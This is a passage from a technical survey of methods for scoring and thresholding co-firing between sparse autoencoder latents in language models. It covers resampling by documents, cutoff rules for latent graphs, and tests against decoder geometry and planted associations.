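(Σ c(d))² / Σ c(d)².

Fifty joint firings have an effective count of 1 if they all occur in one document and 50 if each occurs in a different document. Using the effective count to look up the Poisson interval roughly corrects the interval for every pair, but it requires storing the sum of the squared per-document counts as well as their sum.

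For a shortlist, resampling whole documents gives a more complete answer. It keeps each document's firings together and so preserves the dependence within it:

1. For each document, store its length, the two firing counts and the joint count.
2. Draw documents at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original corpus. Some documents will appear several times and others not at all.
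3. Add up the stored counts and compute the score.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores as the interval.

If a pair's 50 joint firings all come from one document, the resampled joint counts will be 0, 50, 100 or 150. If they come from 50 documents, most will lie between 37 and 64. Resampling individual tokens instead of whole documents would give the narrower range in both cases.

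Resampling fails when a pair fires together in too few documents. Pair D fires together in only one document, which is missing from 37% of the resampled corpora, and the PMI is then minus infinity. A joint count of zero stays at zero in every resample, which wrongly suggests that there is no uncertainty. The Poisson interval represents the uncertainty better in both cases, so resampling is best kept for pairs that fire together in at least ten or so documents.

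Moradi also uses resampling, but to choose the graph settings whose groups of features change least between resamples. Text has to be resampled by whole documents, whereas each row in Moradi's tables is a separate case. Stability alone is not enough, because a dense pair like A has a high joint count in every resample even though its latents are not associated.

### Checking pairs on new text

Counting the selected pairs again in new text addresses the selection problem. Of the 13,400 accidental pairs in the invented dictionary, only one or two would fire together again in a second million tokens. A genuine pair that fires together once per million tokens on average would recur 63% of the time. With ten million new tokens, nearly all such genuine pairs would recur, along with about 13 of the accidental ones.

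The second sample also gives fair estimates of strength, because the researcher did not use its scores to choose the pairs. Reported scores should therefore come only from the second sample. Both samples have to consist of whole documents, since splitting a document between them puts the same burst in both. Copies of the same text, such as licences and website footers, cause the same problem, so they are worth removing before the split.

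### Counting all the pairs

The table of joint counts, BᵀB, is a manageable size for most autoencoders. At four bytes per count, it takes 1.1 gigabytes for 16,384 latents and 69 gigabytes for 131,072. The matrix of firings, B, is harder to store. In the comparison of Mamba and Pythia, the Pythia firings would take 328 gigabytes to store in full at one byte per entry, while the table of joint counts takes 1.6 gigabytes.

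Nagaraj and colleagues fit the calculation onto a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory by loading batches of tokens from disk and multiplying 512 Pythia columns at a time. They stored the zeros and ones in a 16-bit format and the running totals in a 32-bit one. 32-bit floating-point numbers represent every whole number exactly only up to 16,777,216, and beyond that, adding 1 can leave the total unchanged. No count can exceed this limit in a corpus of 10 million tokens, but counts for the densest latents could in 35 million tokens, so 32-bit integers are safer.

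Balcells and colleagues also worked in batches, of 4,096 tokens each. Saving all the activations would have meant storing 3 trillion values, so they added each batch's counts, sums and sums of squares to running totals and computed the scores at the end. Four measures for eleven pairs of adjacent layers took up about 100 gigabytes.

A sparse product avoids most of the arithmetic. If 64 latents fire on a token, only 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries of the table change. A full product for Levinson's 20,480 latents performs 419 million multiplications for the same token, about 100,000 times as many. The real saving in time is smaller, because graphics cards multiply full matrices much faster than they update scattered entries. The procedure for one pass is:

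1. Run a batch of whole documents through the model and the encoder, and list the latents that fire on each token, leaving out special tokens.
2. Add 1 to the joint count of every pair of latents in each token's list.
3. Add each latent's firings to its total, and the number of tokens to N.
4. Write the lists to disk, with the document and position of each token.

The lists for 35 million tokens contain about 2.2 billion firings and take up about 9 gigabytes at four bytes per firing, plus a small index. Once the lists are sorted by latent, a researcher can recount any pair by comparing two lists, without running the model again. The same lists can be used to resample documents for a shortlist, compute effective counts or try a wider window. For the document-level test, B has one row per document instead of one per token, and the same product gives the joint counts.

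## Choosing the cutoff for an associated pair

Most studies need to classify each pair as associated or not, to list the associated pairs or draw a graph with latents as nodes and associated pairs as edges. The pair cutoff is the minimum score for a pair to count as associated. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, so lowering the cutoff enough to admit another 1% of them adds 1.3 million edges.

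Researchers choose the cutoff in several ways, and each way holds something different constant.

| Rule | What the researcher fixes | What changes with the data or the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | the strength of association | the number of edges, which can be zero |
| Significance level | the tolerated rate of false positives | the weakest association that passes |
| Strongest neighbours | the number of edges per latent | the weakest association that passes, latent by latent |
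| Graph size or density | the size of the largest group, or the share of pairs kept | the cutoff itself |
| No cutoff | nothing, or only the sign of the association | the number of edges and their weights |

A fixed cutoff score is the easiest to interpret. Grandien and colleagues treat sibling latents (latents with the same parent) as possibly redundant when their Jaccard index exceeds 0.5, which means they fire together on more than half of the inputs where either fires. About 1,700 latents exceeded this cutoff in one autoencoder trained on CLIP embeddings, and about 700 did in the same type of autoencoder trained on embeddings from DINO, another vision model. The two counts are comparable because they use the same cutoff.

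If the cutoff is a significance level, weaker associations pass as the corpus grows. With a Bonferroni correction for the 209 million pairs in Levinson's autoencoder, two latents with the average firing rate need about 36 joint firings in a million tokens, against 10 expected by chance, a lift of 3.7. In 35 million tokens they need about 460 against 342, a lift of 1.35. A significance level, with or without false-discovery control, is therefore best used as a first filter, followed by a minimum strength.

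A density rule counts a fixed share of pairs as associated. *Anatomy of Post-Training* keeps the top 1% of pairs by normalised mutual information, runs an algorithm that finds densely connected groups, and drops groups of fewer than four latents, which leaves 814 groups. The rule keeps 1% of pairs even if no two latents are related. It links the average latent to 164 others in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and to 328 in a dictionary twice as wide. Mutual information also does not distinguish positive from negative association, so the rule can link two latents that each fire often but rarely fire together.

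### The same cutoff on four pairs

The invented pairs show how much the choice of cutoff depends on the score. Pair A is two unrelated dense latents, pair B is two rare latents that share half their firings, pair C is a narrow latent that fires only when a broad one does, and pair D is two latents that fire together once.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard at least 0.1 | no | yes | no | no |
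| Jaccard at least 0.01 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| PMI at least 3 bits | no | yes | yes | yes |
| PMI at least 13 bits | no | no | no | yes |
| PMI at least 3 bits and at least 10 joint firings | no | yes | yes | no |

Any Jaccard cutoff that keeps C (0.010) also keeps A (0.053), and any PMI cutoff that keeps B also keeps D. Adding a minimum joint count to the PMI rule solves the problem for these four pairs, but no minimum count makes a Jaccard cutoff keep C without A.

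Pair C fails because the Jaccard index of two latents cannot exceed the rarer one's firing count divided by the more common one's. A cutoff of 0.1 therefore excludes every pair whose firing rates differ by more than a factor of ten, even if the rarer latent never fires without the more common one. If a broad latent's firings divide evenly among m narrow latents, its Jaccard index with each is 1/m. A "fleshy fruit" latent that covers four fruits has an index of 0.25 with each, and one that covers fifty has 0.02. The cutoff keeps the small family and discards the large one, although the nesting is perfect in both. A cutoff meant to find nested pairs should apply to a one-way conditional probability, as in the feature families of O'Neill and colleagues, and be combined with a minimum lift so that pairs like A do not pass.

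### A cutoff chosen by graph size

The best-known graph of latents that fire together uses a size rule. Clarke and colleagues, who published it in December 2024, studied layers 0 and 8 of GPT-2 Small and layers 0, 12, 18 and 21 of Gemma-2-2b. They ran the autoencoders over text in batches of 4,096 tokens, about 2 million tokens in the GPT-2 sample, and counted joint firings on the same token. (A latent in GPT-2 Small had to exceed 1.5 to count as firing, and they left out special tokens in Gemma.)

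For the test of independence described earlier, they compared these counts with those expected by chance. They built the graph with the Jaccard index to avoid linking two latents merely because one fires wherever the other does, since a few latents fire on very many tokens.

Almost every latent in the resulting graph had a large number of weak edges. The latents with the most edges turned out to resemble the vectors that the model uses to mark a token's position. To break the graph into readable pieces, Clarke and colleagues searched for a cutoff that left no connected group with more than 200 latents. A connected group is a set of latents in which a path of edges links any two. A binary search for such a cutoff goes as follows:

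1. Start with the range from 0 to 1 and try the midpoint.
2. Delete every edge below it and measure the largest connected group.
3. If the group has more than 200 latents, continue in the upper half of the range. Otherwise continue in the lower half.
4. Repeat until the range is very narrow. Fourteen steps reduce its width to less than 0.0001.

The search works because raising the cutoff can split groups but never merge them. Most latents end up with no edges, and the rest form the groups that Clarke and colleagues examined.

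Several of these groups are convincing. One, in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, has eight latents, seven of which each fire on a different day of the week. The eighth fires along with the day's latent when the token has no space before the word. The researchers found this role because the latent has edges to all the others; examined alone, it looks like a second "Tuesday" latent. Another group, in layer 8, has five latents that fire on different uses of the word "how", such as "how difficult this is" and "how did you meet?". Several of them fire at once on phrases that fall between two uses.

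These examples were found by hand. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues looked for interpretable cases among groups of five to seven latents, and they report that the model's groups were generally harder to interpret than those in GPT-2 Small. The examples show that the method can find meaningful groups, but not how often it does.

### What the size rule cannot support

The search returns a different cutoff for each autoencoder and each sample of text, and Clarke and colleagues do not report the values. A pair of latents with a Jaccard index of 0.12 may have an edge in one dictionary but not in another, so comparing the number of groups across dictionaries does not hold the strength of association fixed.

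The limit of 200 is also a much looser constraint on a small dictionary. It is 26% of a 768-latent autoencoder and 0.4% of a 49,152-latent one, the narrowest and widest tested in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. If edges were placed between latents at random, the largest group would reach 200 latents when the average latent had about 1.2 edges in the small dictionary (0.15% of all pairs connected) and about 0.9 edges in the large one (0.002% connected). Groups with more than one latent would then average about six latents in the small dictionary and four in the large one.

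Clarke and colleagues found that groups of latents shrink as autoencoders get wider, and they attribute this to finer-grained latents that fire more independently. Part of the shrinkage would also occur in a random graph under the same cutoff rule, but real graphs are not random, so we can't use a random graph to calculate how large that part is. Their comparison of observed with expected counts is better evidence for their explanation because it doesn't use a pair cutoff.

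A single group can also determine the cutoff for the whole dictionary. If 300 latents for legal text are strongly linked, the search must raise the cutoff until that group breaks up, which removes the edges from weaker but genuine groups elsewhere. The opening marker had this effect in Gemma-2-2b until the researchers excluded it.

An edge also doesn't show that two latents fire together more often than chance would predict. The search uses only the Jaccard index, and the procedure as described sets no minimum joint count. If 10,000 rare latents each fired once in 2 million tokens, about 25 pairs would fire on the same token by chance. Each pair would have a Jaccard index of 1 and pass any cutoff.

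Latents i and k can belong to the same group through j without ever firing together, so group membership is weak evidence that a particular pair is associated. Absence from a group is equally hard to interpret, because a latent whose best edge fell just below the cutoff looks the same in the graph as one with no association. For example, the autoencoder for GPT-2 Small has a latent for May, but the graph left it isolated, outside the months-of-the-year group.

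Clarke and colleagues investigated a similar gap in Gemma-2-2b, where a group of latents for number words covered "two" to "ten" but not "one". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction in the model's activations that marks number words. The latent that responds most strongly to "one" was closer to this direction than the latents in the group, but it rarely fired with them. The cutoff did not cause this gap, and the researchers suggest that feature absorption may have.

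### Keeping each latent's strongest neighbours

Another way to avoid using one cutoff for all pairs is to rank each latent's partners and keep the top k. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* builds its textbook graph this way from Jaccard scores, then makes the graph symmetric. The paper doesn't state the value of k.

Before choosing edges, the researchers filtered the latents. They compared activity on the biology textbook with activity on history and geology textbooks, and shortlisted 30,000 latents that were distinctive of biology or concentrated in particular parts of the biology textbook. A language model then checked each one against example sentences, and only those that passed could be neighbours. Without this filtering, latents for punctuation and stock phrases would take up many of the places in each latent's top k.

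A neighbour rule ensures that the graph has edges and that one strong group cannot leave the others without any, but it links even latents that have no real partners. A score's rank is not evidence of association, so the rule also needs a minimum joint count and a minimum lift.

Whether a nested pair is kept can depend on how the two latents' rankings are combined. In pair C, the broad latent scores 0.010 with the narrow one, but about 0.053 with any unrelated latent that fires as often as it does. In a dictionary with hundreds of dense latents, the narrow latent therefore won't reach the broad one's top 20. In the narrow latent's ranking, the broad one scores about ten times higher than unrelated dense latents, which score about 0.001. A rule that keeps an edge if either latent is in the other's top 20 will usually keep C, but a rule that requires both will drop it.

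Moradi, writing about features in tables of data, recommends the mutual version, with 10 to 30 neighbours each, because it separates groups more sharply. If the graph then falls into too many pieces, Moradi suggests adding back the links from each feature to its one to three nearest neighbours. The mutual version is sensible for finding tight clusters of similar latents, but the either-side version is better for finding hierarchies.

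### Weighted edges and no cutoff

A researcher with few latents and plenty of data can skip the cutoff. The 16-bit document code of Iacus and Qi has only 120 pairs of bits. They kept all 43 pairs with a positive PMI, weighted each edge by its PMI, and applied the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups whose internal edges weigh more than the nodes' total weights would predict. It found three groups, of five, six and five bits. Of the 77 pairs with a negative phi, 69 joined bits in different groups.

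The researchers repeated the search with 20 random seeds at each of six settings of the algorithm's resolution, which controls how finely it divides the graph. At each resolution, every seed gave the same groups, so the algorithm's random choices did not produce them. The search found the same three groups at resolutions of 0.75, 1 and 1.25, two groups at 0.5, and four at 1.5 and 2. These checks do not test whether other documents would give the same edges, but the sampling error is small because there are 127,600 documents and each bit is active in over a third of them.

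Keeping only pairs with positive PMI still sets a cutoff at zero, which is above the chance level because the limit on active bits pushes the average phi slightly below zero. Some pairs without an edge may therefore fire together more often than expected by chance under this limit.

The approach does not work for a large autoencoder. In Levinson's autoencoder, about 51 million pairs have a phi of zero or more, and PMI weights would be highest for rare pairs that fired together once. Smoothed PMI, or the lower end of each pair's interval, would be a safer weight, but the graph would still be far too dense to read.

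### Stability under resampling

A pair near the cutoff can pass in one sample and fail in the next. Suppose the cutoff is a lift of 8, and a pair has 20 joint firings against an expected 2. Its lift is 10, so it passes. If its count follows a Poisson distribution with mean 20, it will reach the required 16 in about 84% of samples. With ten times as much text and the same lift, it will pass in 99.8%.

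*preliminary results on building graphs from saes* measures this kind of stability for an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents on layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. It predicts each latent's activation from a shortlist of correlated latents using LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Two latents get an edge if each helps to predict the other. The author repeated this on 30 random samples of web text, then reran each sample with every latent's activations shuffled to see how many edges chance would produce.

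| Edge appears in at least | Edges found | Edges expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 samples | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 3 samples | 31,429 | 110 |
| 5 samples | 15,165 | 1 |
| 10 samples | 5,286 | 0 |
| 30 samples | 302 | 0 |

Chance alone would account for about 96% of the edges in the first row, which pools all 30 samples and so collects the accidental edges from each. The share would be lower in a single sample. The table implies an average of at least 12,000 edges per sample, and about 6,600 are expected by chance, so roughly half would be noise. Requiring an edge to appear in a second sample cuts the estimated share of false edges to 3.5%. The author used only one shuffle per sample and calls the work a proof of concept, but the drop from the first row to the second is too large for this to matter much.

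Requiring more stability than necessary can exclude genuine pairs of rare latents, which may not fire at all in some samples. Latents for common words pass most easily because those words recur in every sample. The 302 edges that appeared in every sample connect only 227 latents, and the larger separate groups among them cover possessive pronouns, forms of "to be" and phrases such as "has been". Requiring only two or three appearances, with that cutoff checked against shuffled data, keeps far more of the rare pairs.

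Choosing by stability alone can also lead to trivial graphs, because a graph with no edges and a graph with every edge are both perfectly stable. Moradi picks graph settings by their stability but also requires a minimum quality of grouping, which rules out such graphs.

### Setting and reporting a cutoff

A workable procedure for a large dictionary sets the minimum evidence before the strength, and uses graph size only for display:

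1. Drop pairs with fewer than about 10 joint firings, or whose joint firings come from fewer than five documents.
2. Choose the score for the question and a cutoff that has a meaning on its own scale. For duplicates this could be a Jaccard index of 0.5, and for nested latents a conditional probability of 0.9 with a lift of at least 2.
3. Build the graph again at several cutoffs on either side, for example at lifts of 4, 8 and 16, and at minimum joint counts of 5, 10 and 20. At each setting, record the number of edges, the number of latents with at least one edge, the size of the largest group and the result that the study is about.
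4. Resample whole documents, apply the same rules each time, and record how often each edge survives. Do the same with shuffled firings to estimate how many edges chance produces.
5. Publish the cutoff, the firing threshold, the window, N, and the four counts for every edge, so that other researchers can apply a different cutoff without running the model.

If the graph is too large to read, the researcher can raise the cutoff for the picture but keep the original cutoff for every number in the text.

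The third step often separates findings that depend on the cutoff from those that don't. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports such a check on a different kind of network, where the nodes are LoRA adapters (small add-ons that change an image generator's style or subject) and the edges join adapters that people use together. When the researchers raised the minimum number of uses per adapter from 5 to 50, the number of separate groups, not counting trivial ones, fell from 13 to 5, so the group count depended mostly on how many rare adapters they included. Their main finding, that adapters used mostly with the same image generator are joined more often than chance predicts, held at every setting.

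## Testing whether a measure finds what it should

A measure may pick out the same unhelpful pairs at every cutoff, so a result that holds at all of them can still be wrong. "Associated" can mean that two latents are duplicates, that one is nested in the other, or that both occur in the same kind of text, and a score that ranks pairs well for one purpose may rank them badly for another. Testing a measure therefore requires a standard that doesn't come from the counts themselves. Researchers have used the latents' directions, associations planted in the text, and predictions about a model's behaviour.

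### Agreement with decoder geometry

Li and colleagues used their five measures (Jaccard, Dice, overlap, simple matching and phi) to test whether latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b that fire in the same 256-token blocks also have similar decoder columns. The counts of when latents fire don't use the decoder columns, so agreement between the two would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

For each measure, they scored every pair and applied spectral clustering, which divides items into a chosen number of groups so that high scores fall mostly inside groups. They call the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. They then compared the lobes with the geometry in two ways:

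1. They clustered the same latents again, using the cosine between decoder columns as the score, and measured how well the two groupings matched. Their index, adjusted mutual information, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.
2. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder column. It learned from 80% of the latents and they tested it on the rest, averaging the accuracy over lobes so that a large lobe could not dominate.

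All five measures found the lobe of latents for code and mathematics, but phi gave the best agreement on both tests. To check that the agreement was not due to chance, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the geometric clusters for the first test and replaced the decoder columns with random directions for the second. Phi's agreement was 954 standard deviations above the baseline on the first test and 74 on the second.

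Those two figures compare phi with chance, so they don't show how far it leads the other four measures. They can also make the agreement sound closer than it is. If 16,384 latents fall into two equal groups, shuffling the labels changes the index by only about 0.00006, so 954 standard deviations corresponds to an index of about 0.06. At that index, about 64% of latents land in matching groups, compared with 50% by chance. With more groups, 954 standard deviations would correspond to a higher index, but with this many latents even modest agreement is a very large number of standard deviations from chance.

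The choice of competitors also favoured phi. It was the only one of the five measures that corrects for chance, which matters with 256-token blocks because common latents fire in nearly all of them. The comparison is good evidence for correcting for chance in wide windows, but not for choosing phi over PMI or NPMI, which it did not include.

Checking a measure against a few large groups is also a coarse test. One latent in the code lobe might respond to Python imports and another to closing brackets in C, and the lobe would be correct whether or not that pair should have a high score.

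### Latents can point the same way and never fire together

Testing a measure against geometry assumes that latents with similar directions should fire together. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) use two small examples to prove that neither similarity in direction nor firing together constrains the other, even when the latents reconstruct the model's activations perfectly.

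In the first case, every activation vector is a multiple z of one fixed direction. Two latents have that direction as their decoder column, but one fires when z is at most 2 and the other when z is larger. Their decoder cosine is 1, but they never fire together. If each fired on 1% of tokens, their phi coefficient would be −0.01.

In the second, the activation vector is z times the sum of two perpendicular directions. Each latent covers one direction and fires with strength z. The decoder cosine is 0, but the two latents fire on the same tokens at the same strength. (Suvorikova and colleagues measure activation similarity with the uncentred cosine of the strengths. Phi would also be 1 here, provided z is sometimes zero.)

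Both examples are possible, but training discourages them. A ReLU encoder could not produce the first one exactly, because a latent whose value rises with z cannot drop back to zero when z passes 2. In the second, a single latent pointing along the sum would serve the same purpose with half as many firings. Leask and colleagues found that decoder cosine and activation cosine agree closely above 0.5, which is consistent with this, but they compared latents from two different autoencoders, where close counterparts are common. Within one dictionary, Li and colleagues found that a latent's phi with its nearest neighbours by decoder cosine was higher than with a random latent. The difference was smaller in layer 0 than in layer 12.

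Milder versions of the first example occur when a broad latent splits into narrower ones that keep nearly the same direction but fire on different tokens. A geometric measure would rate these latents as similar, but a co-firing measure would be correct to give them a low score.

Direction is not a reliable guide to function either, so testing whether latents do the same job requires removing them and looking at the output. Suvorikova and colleagues also define a causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each latent is removed. If the rest of the model were linear, this would equal the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two latents' directions after the model has transformed them. Two latents that never fire together would then have a causal similarity of 0, whatever their directions. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.98 could have exactly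 opposite effects if the output depended only on the small part in which the latents' directions differ.

### Recovering planted associations

A more direct test is to add a known association to the text and check whether the measure finds it. Jiang and colleagues did this for pairs of latents that fire in the same documents, using an autoencoder with 65,536 latents on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B.

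To choose a measure, they first scored 1 million pairs of latents on 5,000 documents from the Pile with both NPMI and the larger of the two conditional probabilities, which is the overlap coefficient. They plotted the scores against the similarity of the latents' labels. Many more pairs had a high conditional probability than a high NPMI, which made it hard to place a cutoff on the conditional probability. They chose NPMI for this practical reason, not because a test showed it was more accurate. One would expect many high conditional probabilities in whole documents, though, because a latent present in nearly every document scores high with any partner.

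The first test with planted associations used 990 texts from the Pile and 10 written by a language model. The 10 texts were of three kinds: Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The last kind contains two associations, because economics is paired with both an academic style and a conservative slant. The planted associations appeared among the latent pairs with high NPMI and dissimilar labels.

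They then used 10,000 texts, between 0.1% and 1% of them planted, and kept the pairs with an NPMI above 0.8 and a label similarity below 0.2. The planted associations appeared among these pairs and made up a larger share of them as the number of planted texts rose. For comparison, they divided the texts into ten batches of 1,000 and asked a language model to name up to ten correlations in each. The table gives the number of batches in which the model named the planted correlation.

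| Planted association | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative slant | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The language model usually found each association in at least one batch once there were enough planted texts, but it was unreliable. In the smaller test, its answers changed with the order of the texts, even with sampling randomness turned off. The two methods also had unequal evidence, because at 0.2% a batch held about two planted texts, while the latent counts pooled all twenty.

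The cutoff of 0.8 also restricts which planted associations can be found. Suppose a Croatian latent fires only in the planted texts, and an emoji latent fires in all of them and in some others. Whether the pair passes depends on how many others:

| Planted texts among 10,000 | Lift needed for an NPMI of 0.8 | Most other texts in which the emoji latent can fire |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 251 | 29 |
| 50 | 69 | 94 |
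| 100 | 40 | 151 |

If the emoji latent also fired in 150 other texts, the pair would have an NPMI of 0.74 with 50 planted texts and would fail, even though the Croatian latent never fires without the emoji latent. Recovery therefore depends partly on how distinctive the planted concepts are. Croatian is an easy case because it is rare in the Pile.

Deciding whether a pair matches a planted association also takes some judgement. Jiang and colleagues matched words in the labels, so a pair counted as the Croatian association if one latent's label contained "croatian", "russian" or "slavic" and the other's contained "emoticon" or "emoji". Some word lists are broader, such as "economic", "political" or "business" paired with "academic" or "formal", and ordinary texts could produce matching pairs. Running the same word match on a corpus with no planted associations gives the background rate to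 subtract.

### Checking associations that nobody planted

Real text has no ground truth for which concepts occur together, so Jiang and colleagues built a partial one. They took 5,000 texts from the Pile and 5,000 internet comments, and selected pairs of latents with NPMI above 0.6 and label similarity below 0.2. A language model wrote a new label for each latent separately. It then read a subset of the texts and marked where each labelled concept was present, and the researchers recalculated NPMI from those marks.

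The selected pairs generally had higher recalculated scores than the alternatives. Most of 100 random pairs of latents scored low, as did pairs from a correlated topic model (an older technique that infers topics from which words occur together) with 100 topics. Pairs of concepts proposed by a language model also tended to score lower than the selected pairs.

This is good evidence that the latents' firings track something a reader can see in the text. But it is a circular test of the measure, because the researchers used NPMI both to select the pairs and to evaluate them. They partly addressed this by reporting the larger of each pair's two conditional probabilities, which were also high.

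The larger conditional probability and NPMI can differ a lot. For the internet comments, the language model itself proposed pairing profanity with expressions of strong disapproval or contempt. Of the comments judged to contain profanity, 90% also expressed contempt, but only 8% of the contemptuous comments contained profanity. The larger conditional probability is therefore 0.90, while the reported NPMI is 0.41, below the cutoff of 0.6. Contempt was about twelve times as common as profanity, and the 0.90 should be compared with how often comments express contempt in general.

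Predicting a model's behaviour avoids the circularity. In Tulu-3's training data, mathematics prompts were associated with the phrase "I hope it is correct". This association correctly predicted that Tulu-3 itself would use the phrase, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, never did. The language model that searched the same 10,000 examples for correlations had missed the association. The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Tulu-3's developers had given to the model that wrote the training data. Because this is only one association found by one measure, it supports the general method more than it supports NPMI over phi.

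### Planting pairs in the counts

Planted text tests everything at once, including the labels and the language model that judges them. To test the formula alone, a researcher can plant associations directly in the record of firings:

1. Pick two latents with the firing counts of interest, and shuffle one of them to remove any existing association.
2. Add firings of latent j on a chosen share of the tokens where i fires, and delete the same number of j's other firings, so that both totals stay the same.
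3. Repeat for several hundred pairs of each kind, and score them all.
4. For each measure, set the cutoff that lets through the same small share of shuffled pairs with nothing planted.
5. Record the share of planted pairs that pass, separately for each kind.

The fourth step makes the measures comparable, since a Jaccard index of 0.1 and a PMI of 3 bits are on different scales.

As an illustration, take 1,000,000 tokens and three kinds of planted pair. Two rare latents fire 100 times each and share 5 firings on average, against 0.01 expected by chance. Two common latents fire 10,000 times each and share 500, against 100 expected. The mixed pair is a latent that fires 10,000 times and one that fires 100 times, sharing 50 firings against 1 expected. The unrelated pairs are an equal mixture of the same three kinds, and each cutoff is the lowest that lets through at most one unrelated pair in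 a million. If tokens are independent, the shares of planted pairs found are:

| Measure | Two rare latents | Two common latents | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint count | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Overlap coefficient | 6% | 0% | 100% |
| Jaccard index | 88% | 100% | 0% |
| PMI | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Smoothed PMI, λ = 1 | 74% | 98% | 100% |
| Phi | 88% | 100% | 100% |

PMI does badly because about one in 20,000 of the unrelated rare pairs fires together twice by chance and scores 7.6 bits. The cutoff has to be above that, and neither of the other two kinds of planted pair can reach it.

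Phi does best on this mixture, but the ranking depends on which pairs are planted. For example, one latent might fire only ten times, always alongside another that fires on a tenth of all tokens. By chance, all ten firings would coincide in only one of ten billion such pairs. Phi is 0.0095 for this pair, below its cutoff of about 0.02, so it misses the pair every time, while smoothed PMI finds it. A researcher should therefore plant the kinds of pair the study is looking for, at the firing rates of the actual dictionary. The background should also use real firings, because they come in bursts, which the calculation above ignores.

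This test assumes that the latents preserve the association between features, which absorption can prevent, as in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues. Detecting this loss requires generating activations from known features, training an autoencoder on them, and comparing the latents' scores with the features' scores. *SynthSAEBench* generates artificial data with realistic firing rates, which makes this possible at a larger scale than the toy model's four features.

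### When the choice of measure changes the finding

Another test is whether switching measures changes a study's conclusion, since researchers rarely want the scores for their own sake. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five autoencoders on a small story-writing model, using the same data but different random starting points. They asked whether the five resembled each other less on stories about families than on stories about animals. Each autoencoder had only 64 latents, and they matched latents across autoencoders by the cosine similarity of their activation strengths.

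The measured difference between topics depended on how the matches were combined. It was 15.0 standard errors from zero when each latent counted in proportion to its energy (its mean squared activation), but 1.5 standard errors when all latents counted equally. Matching each latent to exactly one partner gave 1.1 standard errors, and counting how many latents had a shared nearest neighbour gave 6.9. Suvorikova and colleagues point out that these methods estimate different quantities, so a larger figure does not mean that a method is better at detecting the same thing.

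The finding also did not hold in three larger models, each with ten autoencoders of 3,072 latents. The interval for the difference between topics included zero every time. A strong result on one small model can reflect something peculiar to that model.

### Checks that anyone can run

Shuffled data, split halves and reading need no new training and no labelled text.

Estimating how much of a result chance would produce requires rerunning the whole analysis, including any clustering, on shuffled firings. The shuffle has to match the claim. Shifting firings within each document suits a claim about tokens but preserves associations that come from topic. For a claim about documents, one can swap a latent's records between documents of similar length. Li and colleagues shuffled the labels, which breaks every link at once, including any that comes from firing rates. Grouping the latents by firing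 rate alone and checking how well that grouping agrees with the geometry helps rule out firing rates as the explanation.

Splitting the text into halves, again by whole document, tests whether a score repeats on new text. Comparing the halves is more informative within bands of expected count, because scores for common latents repeat well under any measure. Selecting latents on one half and scoring them on the other also keeps selection from inflating the reported scores. Suvorikova and colleagues used half of their documents to select the ten latents that contributed most to the difference between topics. On the other half, those latents accounted for 17% of the difference.

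Neither half can show how much the result depends on the particular autoencoder. With five autoencoders, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the random starting point contributed a standard error of 0.0038, compared with 0.0018 from the sampling of documents. If a second autoencoder of the same kind is available, repeating the analysis on it is more useful than doubling the text. In a simulation with a known answer, their 95% intervals from resampling documents contained the truth 94.5% to 95.5% of the time, but far less often when a few rare documents had a large effect on the estimates.

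Reading is the slowest check, and the easiest to do badly, because the top of the list is always the most convincing part. A better procedure samples pairs at several score levels:

1. Divide the scored pairs into bands, with at least one band below the cutoff, and draw 20 pairs at random from each.
2. For each pair, print five passages where both latents fire, five where only i fires and five where only j does.
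3. Mix the pairs so that the reader does not know which band each came from.
4. Ask the reader to state the relation in a sentence, or to say that there is none.

Multiplying each band's share by its size then gives a rough count of the related pairs. In an invented example, the cutoff lies between the first band and the second:

| Band | Pairs in band | Judged related | Estimated related pairs |
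|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 18 of 20 | 1,800 |
| Middle | 30,000 | 8 of 20 | 12,000 |
| Low | 500,000 | 1 of 20 | 25,000 |

The list above the cutoff is 90% correct, but it holds only about 5% of the related pairs. The 5% figure is much less certain than the 90%. Finding one related pair in a sample of 20 from the lowest band is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, so that band could contain anywhere from 600 to 120,000 related pairs. Twenty pairs per band are enough to estimate what fraction of the list is correct, but estimating how many related pairs it misses takes hundreds of pairs from the lowest band.

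A reader choosing between two measures learns more from the pairs on which they disagree. If phi and smoothed PMI share 700 of their top 1,000 pairs, reading those 700 won't help with the choice. By reading a mixed sample of thirty pairs from the 300 that only phi ranks highly and thirty from the 300 that only smoothed PMI does, the reader can see what each measure adds for the question at hand.
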